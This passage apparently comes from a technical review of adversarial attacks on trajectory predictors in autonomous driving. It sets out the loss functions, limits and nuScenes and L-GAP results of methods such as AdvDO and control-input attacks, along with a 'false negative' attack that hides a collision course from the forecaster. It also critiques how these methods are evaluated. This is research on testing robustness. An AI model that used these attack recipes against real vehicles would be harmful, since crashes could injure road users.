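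PGD now looks for inputs that produce a misleading path D′ close to the reconstructed path D\*. Cao, Xiao and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material*, write out each part of the loss. With the signs arranged so that a lower loss means a better attack, it is

L_adv = −l_obj + α·l_col + β·l_bh + γ·l_dyn

l_obj = (1/T) · Σ ‖y(t) − ŷ(t)‖, summed over t = 1, …, T

l_col = (1/(n−1)) · Σ 1/(‖D′ − X_i‖ + 1), summed over the other road users i

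l_bh = r − S(r) + 0.5, with r = ‖D′ − D\*‖/ε and ε = 1 m

l_dyn = Σ (z − S(z) + 0.5), with z = (q − q_min)/(q_max − q_min), summed over the dynamic quantities q

Here n is the number of road users, and S is the sigmoid function, S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The term l_obj is the forecast error. The collision term l_col grows as the attacking vehicle gets closer to others, and l_bh grows as the path moves away from the original. PGD also keeps every input between fixed bounds. Cao and colleagues set α to 0.3 and β to 0.1 by trial and error.

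The published formulas contain errors. The original adds l_obj with a plus sign, so minimizing the sum would improve the forecast, although the stated aim is to maximize its error. The printed l_dyn also fails to enforce the lower limit, because it keeps falling as a quantity drops below its minimum. With an acceleration range of −2 to 2 m/s², it is 0.38 at zero acceleration, 0 at −2 m/s² and −0.57 at −5 m/s², so minimizing it would favor the spikes that stage one has to remove. The code presumably uses a different formula, such as one that penalizes values both above and below the range.

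The 1 m in l_bh is a scale, not a hard limit. Going from r = 1 to r = 2 adds about 0.85 to l_bh, which adds 0.085 to the weighted loss. An attack therefore gains from the extra metre whenever it raises the average forecast error by more than 9 cm. The collision term, as written, is even weaker. With ten other road users, a path that coincides with one of theirs adds only 0.03.

A planner uses a new history every time it replans, so one misleading forecast may not be enough. AdvDO attacks several consecutive forecasts by optimizing a longer path and adding up the losses for all the histories the predictor will take from it. With four-position histories and six forecasts, the path has ten positions.

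### Results on nuScenes

Cao and colleagues tested two predictors, Trajectron++ (2020) and AgentFormer (2021), on all 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, each with and without a map. AgentFormer is a transformer network in which one vehicle's past can directly influence another's forecast at any time step.

AdvDO comes in two versions. One holds the car's state at the start of the history fixed, and the other holds its present state fixed. For comparison, Cao and colleagues ran the search attack of Zhang and colleagues, both as they understood it and in a corrected form with AdvSim's limits and a limit on curvature. Every attack ran for 30 steps. The ADE in metres was:

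| Predictor | No attack | Search | Corrected search | AdvDO, present state fixed | AdvDO, initial state fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

With the initial state fixed, AdvDO raised ADE by 70 to 85%. For AgentFormer with a map, the share of forecasts that missed by more than a set distance rose from 28% to 44%, and the share that left the road rose from 5% to 10%. The same attack raised ADE by only 49%, from 1.38 to 2.05 m, when Cao and colleagues weighted each error by its influence on the ego vehicle's plan.

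The attack raises error mainly for the attacking vehicle, which these averages don't show. In a separate breakdown, Cao and colleagues report an ADE of 8.12 m for the attacking vehicle under AgentFormer and 2.03 m for the other vehicles. The second figure is barely above the 1.83 m without an attack, so the main results evidently average over all vehicles in the scene. The corresponding figures for Trajectron++ are 8.75 m and 1.98 m. In one of the paper's examples, the attack turns a neighbour's forecast from right to left, but on average other vehicles' forecasts hardly changed.

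It is less clear how much of the 8.12 m comes from mistakes by the predictor. If a car accelerates by an extra 0.89 m/s² throughout a 1.5-second history, it ends 1 m ahead of its original position and 1.33 m/s faster. A forecast that reasonably continues at the new speed will then differ from the original future by 5.3 m on average over six seconds, even though the predictor has made no mistake.

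The version with a fixed present state is a cleaner test because the car ends at the same position, speed and heading as before. It still raised ADE by 15 to 32%. But sparse sampling lets the attacker change the car's apparent final speed even when its true final speed is fixed. Changing the acceleration by 2 m/s² over the last half second moves the previous sample by 25 cm, which changes the speed computed from the last two positions by 0.5 m/s. Continuing at that wrong speed adds 1.6 m to the average error.

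### Why the corrected search attack had almost no effect

Under the search attack, AgentFormer's ADE with a map rose from 1.83 to 2.34 m, and 10% of the histories broke the curvature limit. With the corrected limits, none did, and the ADE rose only to 1.88 m. These results are not enough to conclude that the attack had worked only because of impossible histories, or that AgentFormer is robust against possible ones.

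The AdvDO results contradict the second conclusion. AdvDO takes its vehicle limits from the same source and reached 3.39 m, or 2.23 m without moving the present state. Misleading histories therefore existed within those limits, but the corrected search attack did not find them. Someone testing with only that attack would have measured a 3% increase and concluded that the predictor was nearly immune.

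The first conclusion is also doubtful. If the 10% of histories that broke the curvature limit had caused the entire increase of 0.51 m, the increase in those scenes would have averaged about 5 m, with none in the others. The correction also replaced the other limits, so curvature alone may not explain the fall to 1.88 m.

The search procedure probably causes much of the failure, because tighter limits make its θ rule shrink the whole perturbation more often. AdvDO can instead reduce a single input and leave the rest unchanged. The search attack also had 30 rounds here, compared with up to 100 in the original work.

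The comparison is not quite even, because AdvDO's 1 m term is only a penalty, whereas the search attack has a hard limit. AdvDO could therefore move the history further, but the similarity measures suggest that this does not explain its advantage, at least over the original search attack.

### Evidence that the paths are realistic

Cao and colleagues compared the adversarial histories with the originals on several measures, using AgentFormer with a map as their case study. Lower values mean a smaller change.

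| Measure | Search | AdvDO, initial state fixed | AdvDO, present state fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | 0.356 | 0.230 | 0.189 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.249 | 0.143 | 0.056 |
| Area between the paths | 0.889 | 0.593 | 0.305 |
| Change in influence on nearby vehicles | 2.33 | 1.34 | 1.12 |

Dynamic time warping adds up the distances between two paths after stretching their timing to align them as closely as possible. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path while a dog walks the other, if neither may turn back. The last row is an estimate of how much the changed path would affect the plans of vehicles within 5 m.

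AdvDO's paths stay closer to the originals on every measure in the table, but closeness alone doesn't make a path drivable. The Fréchet distance also helps show how much of the large forecast errors comes from the predictor itself, because it is at least as large as the gap between the two paths' end points. If the unit is metres, the attacking vehicle's present position moved by 14 cm or less on average. With steady extra acceleration, a shift of that size accounts for only about 0.8 m of forecast error, so most of the error would be a real failure of the predictor. But the supplement gives no unit, and the positions may have been rescaled.

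The violation counts are of little use for judging AdvDO. Cao and colleagues counted only violations of the curvature limit, and they explain in the supplement that this measure suits only the search attack. AdvDO's violation rate is 0% because its inputs are bounded, and that figure does not cover tire grip.

The counts for the search attack have a different weakness. If they were calculated from the 2 Hz positions, they depend on the kind of curvature estimate that Cao and colleagues consider unreliable.

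On average, the five drivers in the human study considered 2.2 of the 50 adversarial paths rule-breaking, with a spread of 1.3. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the drivers would have flagged as many in a set of 50 ordinary recordings or 50 paths from the search attack.

If training on adversarial histories makes a predictor more accurate, that is weak evidence that the histories resemble real driving, because random disturbances can also improve accuracy. Cao and colleagues used AdvDO to generate extra training data, with the forecast pushed left, right, forwards or backwards, and AgentFormer's ADE on unaltered histories fell from 1.83 to 1.69 m. They take this as a sign that the paths are faithful to real driving. But Schumann and colleagues averaged ADAPT's forecasts over randomly disturbed control inputs, and its ADE on unattacked roundabout recordings also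 fell, from 0.54 to 0.49 m.

### What the attack did to a planner

Cao and colleagues connected the predictor to two planners to see whether bad forecasts cause accidents. The rule-based planner keeps to the centre of the lane. The second planner samples possible paths and uses model predictive control (MPC), which chooses the best sequence of controls over a short horizon. In the open-loop test, the ego vehicle planned once and followed that plan for six seconds. In the closed-loop test, it replanned every half second, and AdvDO attacked six consecutive forecasts. The table gives the number of scenes out of 150.

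| Outcome | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, rule-based planner | 26 | 12 |
| Collision, MPC planner | 10 | 7 |
| Left the road, MPC planner | 43 | 23 |

Replanning roughly halved the collisions of the rule-based planner and the road departures of the MPC planner. The rule-based planner is designed never to leave the road, which also prevents it from dodging oncoming traffic and may explain why it had more collisions.

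The results lack a baseline without an attack, so they don't show how many of these accidents the attack caused. This matters most for the road departures, because the planner left the road in 43 of 150 scenes and may well have done so in some of them even with correct forecasts.

The other vehicles also replayed their recorded paths, so they could not react. In one published example, a false forecast makes the ego vehicle stop and another vehicle hits it from behind, though a real driver might have braked. Cao and colleagues also demonstrate collisions in the driving simulator CARLA on their project page, without reporting how often they occur.

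### Does an attacker need the true path?

Stage one does not recover the correct dynamic quantities, although Cao and colleagues justify it by claiming that without them no one can determine whether a path is realistic, let alone generate a new one. In the worked example, a car that is braking at 2 m/s² and has slowed to 8.6 m/s fits the four samples exactly, and so does a car that is speeding up at 2 m/s² and already travels at 9.2 m/s. Both stay within the limits. The loss does not favor either, so the result depends on the starting guess and on when the optimizer stops.

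This hardly matters to an attacker, who drives the adversarial path rather than the original one and knows the attacking vehicle's speed from its instruments. The attack needs only one drivable path through the adversarial samples, and stage two produces a candidate path along with those samples. Whether that candidate is drivable does not depend on how the original driver moved between samples.

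The claim is therefore too strong as a statement about what a vehicle can do. Second differences can show that a history is physically impossible, and finding one drivable path through the samples can show that it is possible. Neither test requires the true acceleration. The path must respect every relevant limit, including grip, and AdvDO's lack of a grip limit is a more serious gap than the ambiguity of its reconstruction.

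The true quantities do matter for judging whether an ordinary driver would drive a path, because a smooth drive and a jerky one can pass through the same four sampled positions. They also matter when limits are relative to the original drive. If an attack may change the acceleration by up to 2 m/s² and the estimate of the original acceleration is off by 1 m/s², the permitted range is off by the same amount.

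They matter again when the predictor receives measured speeds. A predictor that receives only positions cannot distinguish the braking car from the accelerating car. If it also receives the present speed, the two inputs differ by 0.6 m/s, which changes a constant-speed forecast by about 2 m on average over six seconds. The ambiguity that makes realism hard to judge could therefore let an attacker mislead such a predictor without moving any recorded position. AdvDO's experiments do not explore this option.

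### Later attacks on control inputs

Schumann and colleagues adapted the method to data with positions only. Their 2025 attack skips the dense reconstruction, because their recordings already have ten positions per second. Instead they smooth the positions with a Savitzky-Golay filter and invert the vehicle model directly. They also turn the closeness penalty into a real boundary. Their penalty on a position that has moved by d metres is

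−ln(0.9 − d)

which grows without limit as d approaches 0.9 m. If a step would cross the boundary, the attack halves the step until it no longer does. The figure of 0.9 m comes from a lane 3.5 m wide and a car 1.7 m wide.

They compared three attacks on Trajectron++ using 1,024 left turns that 16 people drove in a simulator. Each history had twelve positions, and the forecast covered the next 1.2 seconds. These are the results when the attacks maximized ADE and had no limit on the future path:

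| Attack | ADE | Average acceleration | Average curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² | 0.006 per metre |
| Positions, without vehicle limits | 4.05 m | 53 m/s² | 21 per metre |
| Search attack | 3.07 m | 49 m/s² | 20 per metre |
| Control inputs | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.006 per metre |

The position attacks look three to four times as strong, but they require an average acceleration of about five times what tyres can provide. One would expect accelerations of this size from shifts of a few tens of centimetres at 10 Hz. The curvatures, which correspond to a turning radius of 5 cm, are less informative because any sideways jitter of a nearly stationary car produces huge values.

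The search attack did badly here partly because its limits came from this dataset's recorded drives, some of which ended in collisions with extreme accelerations. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest basing the limits on typical values instead of the most extreme ones. Their own attack also takes its absolute acceleration limits from these recordings, but it keeps each acceleration within 2 m/s² of the original as well, and this second limit does most of the constraining.

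The control attack has the smallest effect in this comparison, but AdvDO had the largest on nuScenes. The two results are compatible. On nuScenes, at 2 Hz, even position attacks gain little from zigzags unless the shifts are large, and the search attack ran under much tighter limits. At 10 Hz with loose limits, a position attack can use movements that no control attack can reproduce.

Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, extended the tests to newer predictors on recordings from German roundabouts. They generated control attacks, with a limit on the future path, against ADAPT, AutoBot and Wayformer, then tested each set of histories on all three and on a fourth predictor, FJMP. The scores count only the best of six forecasts. For predictors trained on the roundabout data, AutoBot's error rose from 1.6 to 14.5 m and Wayformer's from 1.4 to about 10.2 m, while ADAPT's rose from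 1.7 to 2.3 m at most.

AutoBot's error lies between 14.47 and 14.50 m in all nine conditions, whether the attack targeted AutoBot or another model, and whether positions could move by 0.25 m or by 1 m. Schumann and colleagues conclude that attacks on one model also work on another, so an attacker does not need access to the predictor in the car. But an optimized attack should normally get stronger when positions can move four times as far, and should do best against the model it was optimized for. Something common to all nine conditions is a more likely cause of these errors than transfer between models, possibly the conversion of positions into inputs and back. Schumann and colleagues themselves suggest that smoothing during this conversion may have helped ADAPT.

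The same suspicion applies to the team's 2026 result for Trajectron++ on roundabouts, where the error was already 4.99 m with a limit of 0.25 m and rose only to 6.34 m with a limit of 1 m. Running the original histories through the conversion without attacking them, and measuring the error, would settle this. AdvDO's results need the same control, because stage one may change a forecast before stage two begins.

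Control attacks are also used to test complete driving systems, where they change a vehicle's future path instead of its history. *KING* (2022) uses gradients through a bicycle model to steer several vehicles towards the ego vehicle, while penalties discourage them from colliding with one another or leaving the road. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) optimizes acceleration and steering angle against a network that imitates the planner under attack. This network replans as the attacking vehicle moves, so the search accounts for the ego vehicle's reactions, unlike a search against a fixed recording. The method also penalizes unrealistic jerk. To avoid finding the same failure repeatedly, it sorts attacks by type and keeps the one of each type that comes closest to the ego vehicle.

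Optimizing controls instead of positions keeps an attack consistent with the geometry of steering, but the attack can still require more grip than the tires have unless the method limits this separately. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* makes the broader claim that optimizing controls keeps every attack physically drivable.

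## Whether the changed past still fits the driver's next manoeuvre

A control attack can produce a past that a car could drive, but the usual error measures still compare the forecast with the future in the original recording. Once an attack has changed the car's position, speed or heading, the car may be unable to drive that recorded future, so a forecast that differs from the recording may be right. Schumann and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2025 and proposed changing the future along with the past, while keeping both close to the original drive.

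### When a "wrong" forecast is right

Suppose a car reaches a junction at 8 m/s and turns left on a curve with a radius of 8 m. The turn requires a sideways acceleration of 8²/8 = 8 m/s², just within the 9 m/s² that tyres can provide on a dry road. An attack changes the history so that the car arrives at 10 m/s. The same curve would require 10²/8 = 12.5 m/s², so the car can't follow it without slowing down first. The tightest curve it can follow at 10 m/s has a radius of 11.1 m.

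If the predictor forecasts exactly that wider curve, it places the faster car 8.7 m forward and 4.2 m to the left one second into the turn. The original car has moved 6.7 m forward and 3.7 m to the left by then, so the usual measure gives the forecast an error of 2 m, even though the faster car could not turn more tightly at that speed.

A control attack can come close to this example. A history of twelve positions, a tenth of a second apart, lasts 1.1 seconds. An extra acceleration of 1.5 m/s² over that time puts the car 0.9 m ahead of its original position and makes it 1.6 m/s faster. At 9.6 m/s, the curve requires a lateral acceleration of 11.6 m/s².

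Even on a straight road, such a car can't rejoin its recorded future quickly. It has to brake until it has fallen back to the recorded positions, then speed up to match the recorded speed. If its acceleration can differ from the recorded value by at most 2 m/s², this takes 2.6 seconds. A forecast that covers the next 1.2 seconds should therefore differ from the recorded future throughout.

Changing the history can also make the recorded future unlikely but still possible. Schumann and colleagues attacked histories from L-GAP, a simulator dataset in which drivers turn left across the path of an oncoming ego vehicle and either go first or wait. Suppose half of the drivers go first, and 60% of them speed up on the approach, compared with 10% of those who wait. Then 86% of the drivers who speed up go first. If an attack adds this acceleration to the history of a driver who waited, the best available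 forecast is that the car will go first, but that forecast will be scored as a large error. Checking physical limits won't reveal the problem, because a car that has sped up slightly can still stop.

Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, argue that a forecast for L-GAP should include both outcomes, because their average may be a path that no driver would choose. ADE can penalize a forecast for including both. If the two outcomes are 4 m apart on average and the predictor gives each a 50% chance, the average error over its sampled forecasts is 2 m, whichever the driver chooses. An attack that makes the predictor less certain therefore raises ADE, even when the uncertainty is justified.

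### How the attack changes the future too

The method first recovers the acceleration and curvature at every step of the recording, including the future part. It then repeats three steps 100 times:

1. Add the current changes to the past and future inputs, and run the vehicle model forward from the first recorded state. The changed future begins wherever the changed past ends.
2. Give the changed past to the predictor and compute the loss, which combines the attacker's objective with a penalty for moving away from the original drive.
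3. Adjust all the inputs to lower the loss, and bring any input that has broken a limit back to that limit.

The input limits are the same as when the attack changes only the past. Acceleration can differ from its original value by up to 2 m/s² in either direction and curvature by up to 0.05 per metre, and both must stay within the absolute limits.

The predictor never receives the future positions, so changing the future inputs can't affect the forecast. When the attacker wants a large forecast error, they use these inputs only to steer the car back towards its recorded path. If no permitted correction keeps the car close enough to that path, the attacker has to change the past less.

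The penalty for a position d metres from the original is again −ln(d_max − d), with d_max = 0.9 m. Schumann and colleagues define d in two ways. The time-specific distance is measured to the car's original position at the same moment. The path-specific distance is measured to the nearest point on the recorded path, regardless of when the car passed it. If a car follows its recorded path but is half a metre ahead of its original position, its time-specific distance is 0.5 m and its path-specific distance is zero.

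For the past, they tested the time-specific distance both alone and combined with the path-specific distance. The combination uses the path-specific distance at every step and adds the time-specific distance at the present moment, so that the car can still complete its turn safely from there. For the future, they used only the path-specific distance, reasoning that the changed future just has to preserve the manoeuvre.

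This choice permits the left turn in the first example. The faster car follows the recorded curve exactly, so the penalty on its future is as low as possible. The curvature is still 0.125 per metre, below the absolute limit of 0.2. The attack has no limit on tyre grip, so it would allow a turn that requires 11.6 m/s² of lateral acceleration. A friction circle applied to the future inputs would rule out this turn.

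The path-specific distance also doesn't distinguish the two L-GAP manoeuvres when they follow the same path, as they may when one driver goes first and the other waits before turning. The input limits and the short forecast restrict how far the timing can change. However, a car that is already 0.9 m ahead and 1.6 m/s faster, and then accelerates by an extra 2 m/s², is 4.3 m further along after 1.2 seconds. In a tight gap, that could be the difference between passing in front of the ego vehicle and hitting it.

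### What the constraint did to the attack

In their comparison on 1,024 left turns, Schumann and colleagues also ran the control attack with the future constrained. They had trained the predictor, Trajectron++, on nuScenes as well as L-GAP, because a predictor that had only seen cars turn left or wait might fail on any other movement. They requested each forecast when the ego vehicle could only just stop before the junction, so a wrong forecast would leave little time to recover.

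These are the results with time-specific limits on the past. The last two columns describe the attacks that aimed at ADE.

| Attack | ADE when aiming at ADE | ADE when aiming at FDE | Largest shift in the past | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 m | 0.115 m | – | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions | 4.045 m | 3.983 m | 0.77 m | 53 m/s² |
| Search attack | 3.073 m | 2.283 m | 0.71 m | 49 m/s² |
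| Control inputs | 1.030 m | 1.059 m | 0.84 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Control inputs, future constrained | 0.250 m | 0.581 m | 0.15 m | 0.9 m/s² |

Constraining the future removes about three quarters of the control attack's ADE, leaving it only 13.5 cm higher than without an attack.

This drop overstates the effect of the constraint. When the attack targeted FDE under the same limits, it produced an ADE of 0.581 m, more than twice the 0.250 m it produced when targeting ADE. The ADE search therefore missed a much worse history that the limits allowed. Judged by the FDE attacks, constraining the future reduces ADE by 45% rather than 76%.

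Schumann and colleagues explain that the last forecast step usually has the largest error, and ADE averages it with smaller ones. The penalty probably contributes too. Methods that use a logarithmic barrier normally reduce its weight during the search so that the result can end up close to the limit. The published formula has no such weight, and the penalty already rises by 1.1 per metre before the attack has moved the car. Jeroen Hagenus's 2024 thesis version of this work uses squared distances in the attacker's objective, so extra error improves the objective only slightly while the error is small. A search that starts from an ADE of 0.115 m may therefore make little progress.

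The same kind of calculation as for AdvDO suggests how much of the error comes from the change in driving. If the largest shift is at the present position and comes from a steady extra acceleration, a car that ends 0.84 m ahead is also 1.5 m/s faster. A forecast that continues at the new speed then differs from the recorded future by 1.8 m on average, compared with a reported ADE of 1.03 m. With the future constrained, the shift is 0.15 m and the same calculation gives 0.33 m, compared with a reported 0.25 m. In both cases, a sensible forecast of the changed drive could produce an error at least as large as the one reported.

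This calculation assumes that the shift is along the road and grows with the square of time, as it would under steady acceleration. That growth pattern fits most of the control attacks, whose average shift over the history is about a third of the largest one. The averages show that the rise in ADE is not enough to conclude that Trajectron++ was wrong, though they don't prove that it was right in any particular scene.

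The constrained attack therefore solves only part of the problem. It keeps the changed future close to the recorded path, but its ADE still compares the forecast with the original future, step by step. The natural comparison is with the changed future, which the method already computes. If the forecast matched that future, the predictor would have handled the changed driving correctly. But this ADE would also depend on which of several possible futures the attack had chosen, so it would be most informative alongside the original measure.

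A large ADE is also a poor indicator of danger. Without an attack, 1.5% of forecasts had the turning car hit the ego vehicle. The position attack, with an ADE of 4 m, reduced this to 0.7%, while the constrained attack raised it to 2.1%. Schumann and colleagues suggest that large errors often turn the forecast into a curve so wide that it misses the ego vehicle. Even attacks aimed directly at producing a false collision raised the share only to about 2%.

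All of these results come from one predictor and one type of manoeuvre in a simulator. The forecast also covers only 1.2 seconds, while a quarter circle with a radius of 8 m is 12.6 m long and takes 1.6 seconds at 8 m/s. The forecast would therefore miss the end of such a turn even if both started together. In the unaltered histories, the average curvature was only 0.006 per metre, which suggests that most drivers had hardly started turning. The constraint keeps the car near its recorded path for the first part of the turn but does not guarantee that it can finish the turn.

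Recorded crashes are another weakness, even with the 2 m/s² limit relative to the original drive. If a recorded driver brakes violently just before a crash, the attack can start from that braking and stay within both the relative and absolute limits.

In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, Schumann and three co-authors report significant increases in prediction errors and collision rates for two predictors across several datasets. The small effect on the original left turns may be partly due to the short forecast or the choice of settings, since this type of attack raised Trajectron++'s ADE on L-GAP much more in their smoothing study from the same year.

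### Hiding a collision course

Most collision attacks are designed to make the predictor forecast a crash that won't happen, so that the ego vehicle brakes unnecessarily. Schumann and colleagues also tried the reverse, which they call a false negative collision attack. The attacking vehicle is on course to hit the ego vehicle, but the forecast shows it passing safely. The ego vehicle would then have no reason to brake until it was too late.

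With simplified notation, the attack minimizes

L = min over t of ‖y′(t) − e(t)‖ + (1/T) · Σ ‖m′(t) − m(t)‖

Here y′(t) is the attacking vehicle's changed future, and e(t) is the ego vehicle's recorded future. The first term is the smallest distance between them over all time steps, so minimizing it steers the attacking vehicle towards the ego vehicle. In the second term, m′(t) is the average forecast from the changed history, and m(t) is the average forecast from the original one. Keeping this term small makes the forecast look as if the history had not changed. Tan and colleagues had already attacked predictors by pulling the forecast towards a chosen path, and here the chosen path is the original forecast.

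With the control version, the attacking vehicle's bounding box, moving along the changed future, overlapped the ego vehicle's box at one or more of the twelve future steps in 72% of scenes. The ego vehicle follows its recorded path without reacting. The calculation doesn't use the forecast, so the 72% measures how often the attack created a collision course and doesn't by itself show that the predictor missed any of them.

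The predictor missed nearly all of the real collision courses. The attacking vehicle hit the ego vehicle in only 1.8% of the forecasts. Even if all of these forecasts came from scenes with a real collision course, they would make up only 2.5% of the forecasts in those scenes. The ADE against the recorded future was 0.12 m, almost the same as without an attack.

It is much less clear that the attack misled the predictor. The largest shift in the past averaged 7 cm, and the second term of the loss favours histories that leave the forecast unchanged. The collision comes from the future inputs, which the predictor never receives. One driver completes the turn safely and another steers into the ego vehicle after almost the same history, and no predictor could reliably distinguish the two using only those twelve positions.

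The position attacks support this reading. They achieved similar collision rates of 71 to 74%, although their past accelerations averaged 36 to 41 m/s², compared with 0.85 m/s² for the control attack. We would expect the rates to differ more if they depended on how the attack changed the history. They probably depend mostly on how far the vehicle can move after the present.

That distance is considerable. Schumann and colleagues list these results without the constraint on the future path, so only the input limits apply. In 1.2 seconds, a 2 m/s² change in acceleration can move a car travelling at 8 m/s about 1.4 m forwards or backwards from its original position. A curvature change of 0.05 per metre adds about 3.2 m/s² of sideways acceleration and moves the car about 2.3 m to the side. Near an oncoming car, this may often be enough to turn a close pass into a collision.

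The experiments lack a control in which the attack changes only the future and leaves the past exactly as recorded. This would show how much the changed history matters. If about 72% of scenes still ended on a collision course, the changes to the past would have contributed nothing. It would also help to know how many of the original drives ended in an overlap, since L-GAP contains several crashes.

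The ego vehicle is in danger in either case. A driver with an ordinary history can cause a crash within 1.2 seconds, and a planner that avoids only the forecast positions can't protect against this. Any forecast from past positions has this limit, so making the network more robust won't remove it. A planner can instead leave room for everything the other car could physically do.

Some behaviour is hard to forecast even without an attack. In the supplement to the search-attack paper, Zhang (2022) gives two examples, a car stopping at a stop sign and a car turning right at an intersection. The supplement also describes adversarial histories that hide existing driving behaviour. If the predictor would have forecast the manoeuvre from the unchanged history, hiding it is stronger evidence of a flaw, because the change to the history caused the failure.

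### Other ways to connect a changed past to a real future

Schumann and colleagues say that both position attacks in their comparison constrain only the past. This is true of the version of the search attack they ran, but the original by Zhang and colleagues also applies its movement limits across the join between the changed history and the recorded future.

This makes a large difference for a car driving straight at a steady speed in nuScenes. If the present position moves by s metres and the next three stay fixed, the jerk across those four positions is s/Δt³. The jerk limits therefore allow a shift of at most 3.91 × 0.5³ = 0.49 m along the road and 1.07 × 0.5³ = 0.13 m sideways. The car must also appear to return to its recorded position within half a second. The check removes most of the cases in which the recorded future is clearly out of reach, although passing it doesn't prove that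 a car could drive the combined path. The criticism therefore applies less to Zhang and colleagues' published results than to the 10 Hz version.

Cao and colleagues address this more directly in a version of AdvDO that keeps the car's present state unchanged. The recorded future starts from exactly that state, so it remains as drivable as before in their vehicle model.

Keeping the present state unchanged can still leave a sudden jump in steering. A car may end its changed past turning right and begin its recorded future turning left, but a real driver needs time to turn the wheel. The jump is small if the curvatures are small, and limiting how fast curvature can change between the past and the future would prevent it. Keeping the present state unchanged also excludes genuine attacks that depend on changing the last position, such as those on FQA. SA-Attack keeps the recorded end point for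 a purpose similar to that of keeping the present state.

Other attacks aim for a particular effect on the forecast. Tan and colleagues measure how close the forecast comes to the attacker's chosen path, so their main result doesn't depend on the recorded future. It shows that the attacker can control the forecast, but the forecast is wrong only if the car then takes a different path.

An ordinary change in speed can also produce the 3 m lengthwise shift that Li and colleagues count as a misread manoeuvre. A car that gains 0.35 m through steady extra acceleration over a 1.5-second history is 0.47 m/s faster at the end. If it continues at that speed, it will be 3.2 m ahead of its recorded position after six seconds. A forecast that correctly predicts this steady speed would then exceed the threshold.

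A driver's past and future positions form one continuous path. To keep misleading the ego vehicle for several seconds, an attacker has to drive through changed positions that the first forecasts were meant to predict. A test should therefore first specify the path the attacker goes on to drive, then judge the forecast against it.

Comparing decisions instead of distances would test more directly whether an attack changed the manoeuvre. In *STEP*, Schumann and colleagues sort forecasts at roundabouts by whether a driver enters ahead of a circulating car or waits. On unaltered recordings, predictors scored 0.97 to 0.99 at ranking drivers who entered above drivers who waited, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For attacked histories, *STEP* reports only the displacement error.

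Figueiredo and colleagues also include the ego vehicle's response. In their test on 200 unattacked L-GAP inputs, the ego vehicle goes ahead only if the forecast gives the other driver more than a 95% chance of waiting. They count the decision as risky if the other driver then goes too. The same test could be applied to attacked histories, with the attacker's actual next move as the correct answer. A forecast that was 2 m off but led to the same safe decision would count as harmless.

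## Whether a computed history survives driving, sensing and tracking

In most experiments so far, researchers fed the adversarial history directly into the predictor. On a road, an attacker controls only where the attacking vehicle goes or what stands near it. The ego vehicle's sensors, detector and tracker then produce the history, which will differ from the computed one.

### From the planned path to the received history

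Driving introduces the first differences from the computed history. At 10 m/s, a car that runs 0.05 s late is half a metre behind its planned position, which is as far as some attacks allow a position to change. A constant delay does little harm because it leaves the speed and the shape of the path unchanged, but a delay that varies from sample to sample adds false accelerations. Lou and colleagues and Yu and colleagues avoid driven attacks because they consider a precomputed path too hard to follow precisely, though neither team measured how large the driving errors would be.

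The toy predictor from the start of this report amplifies detection errors. It forecasts 2b − a from the last two sideways positions, a and b. If each position has an independent error of 10 cm, the forecast has an error of √5 × 10 cm ≈ 22 cm.

The tracker then changes the positions again. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts each object's position by assuming steady motion, then moves that estimate part of the way towards the new detection. Trackers also lose objects briefly. To prepare predictors for this, *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* deleted up to about 60% of the positions during training and filled each gap with the nearest tracked position. In a nuScenes history, one lost sample removes a quarter of the positions the attacker controls.

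Ordinary forecasts have the same problems. According to the 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues, predictors trained on curated tracks often perform poorly on real perception output. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) tested predictors with artificial tracking noise and with a real tracker, and found that good tracking helps considerably but that a predictor without tracking may be safer if the tracker is noisy. Da Silva Martins (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, gives the predictor the tracker's uncertainty about each position so that it can rely less on doubtful ones. This would do little against a driven attack in clear view, where the tracker's uncertainty would be low.

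### How timing and averaging change a zigzag

The attacker doesn't choose when the ego vehicle samples. Suppose the attacker computes a zigzag for the toy predictor at 2 Hz, with positions alternating between 0.2 m right and 0.2 m left. A car can barely drive this by weaving smoothly once a second, which requires 7.9 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The table compares this weave with the gentle drift from an earlier section, which goes half a metre to the left and back over three seconds. Positions are in metres, and left is positive.

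| What the predictor receives | Zigzag: last two positions | Forecast | Drift: last two positions | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples at the planned times | −0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.13, 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Samples 0.25 s earlier | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.03, 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Samples 0.25 s later | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.25, 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Each position averaged with its two neighbours | 0.07, −0.07 | −0.20 | 0.17, 0.33 | 0.50 |

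A shift of half a sampling interval removes the zigzag, because every sample then falls where the car crosses the centre of its weave. Averaging reduces the zigzag to a third of its size and reverses it, so the forecast moves to the wrong side. The drift keeps most of its effect in every row.

A live system would have to wait to average the newest position with a later one, but filters that don't use later positions also weaken a zigzag. For example, a filter that moves its estimate halfway towards each new detection again shrinks a continuing zigzag to a third of its size.

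With 9 m/s² of grip, a car needs at least 0.94 s to complete a weave of 0.2 m to each side. Half a sampling interval at 10 Hz is 0.05 s, and the car's sideways position changes by at most 7 cm in that time. Averaging three consecutive positions removes only about 14% of the weave. It would reduce the size of a zigzag that alternates with every sample by two thirds, but no car could drive one. At 10 Hz, smoothing therefore mostly removes histories that a good vehicle model would already have excluded.

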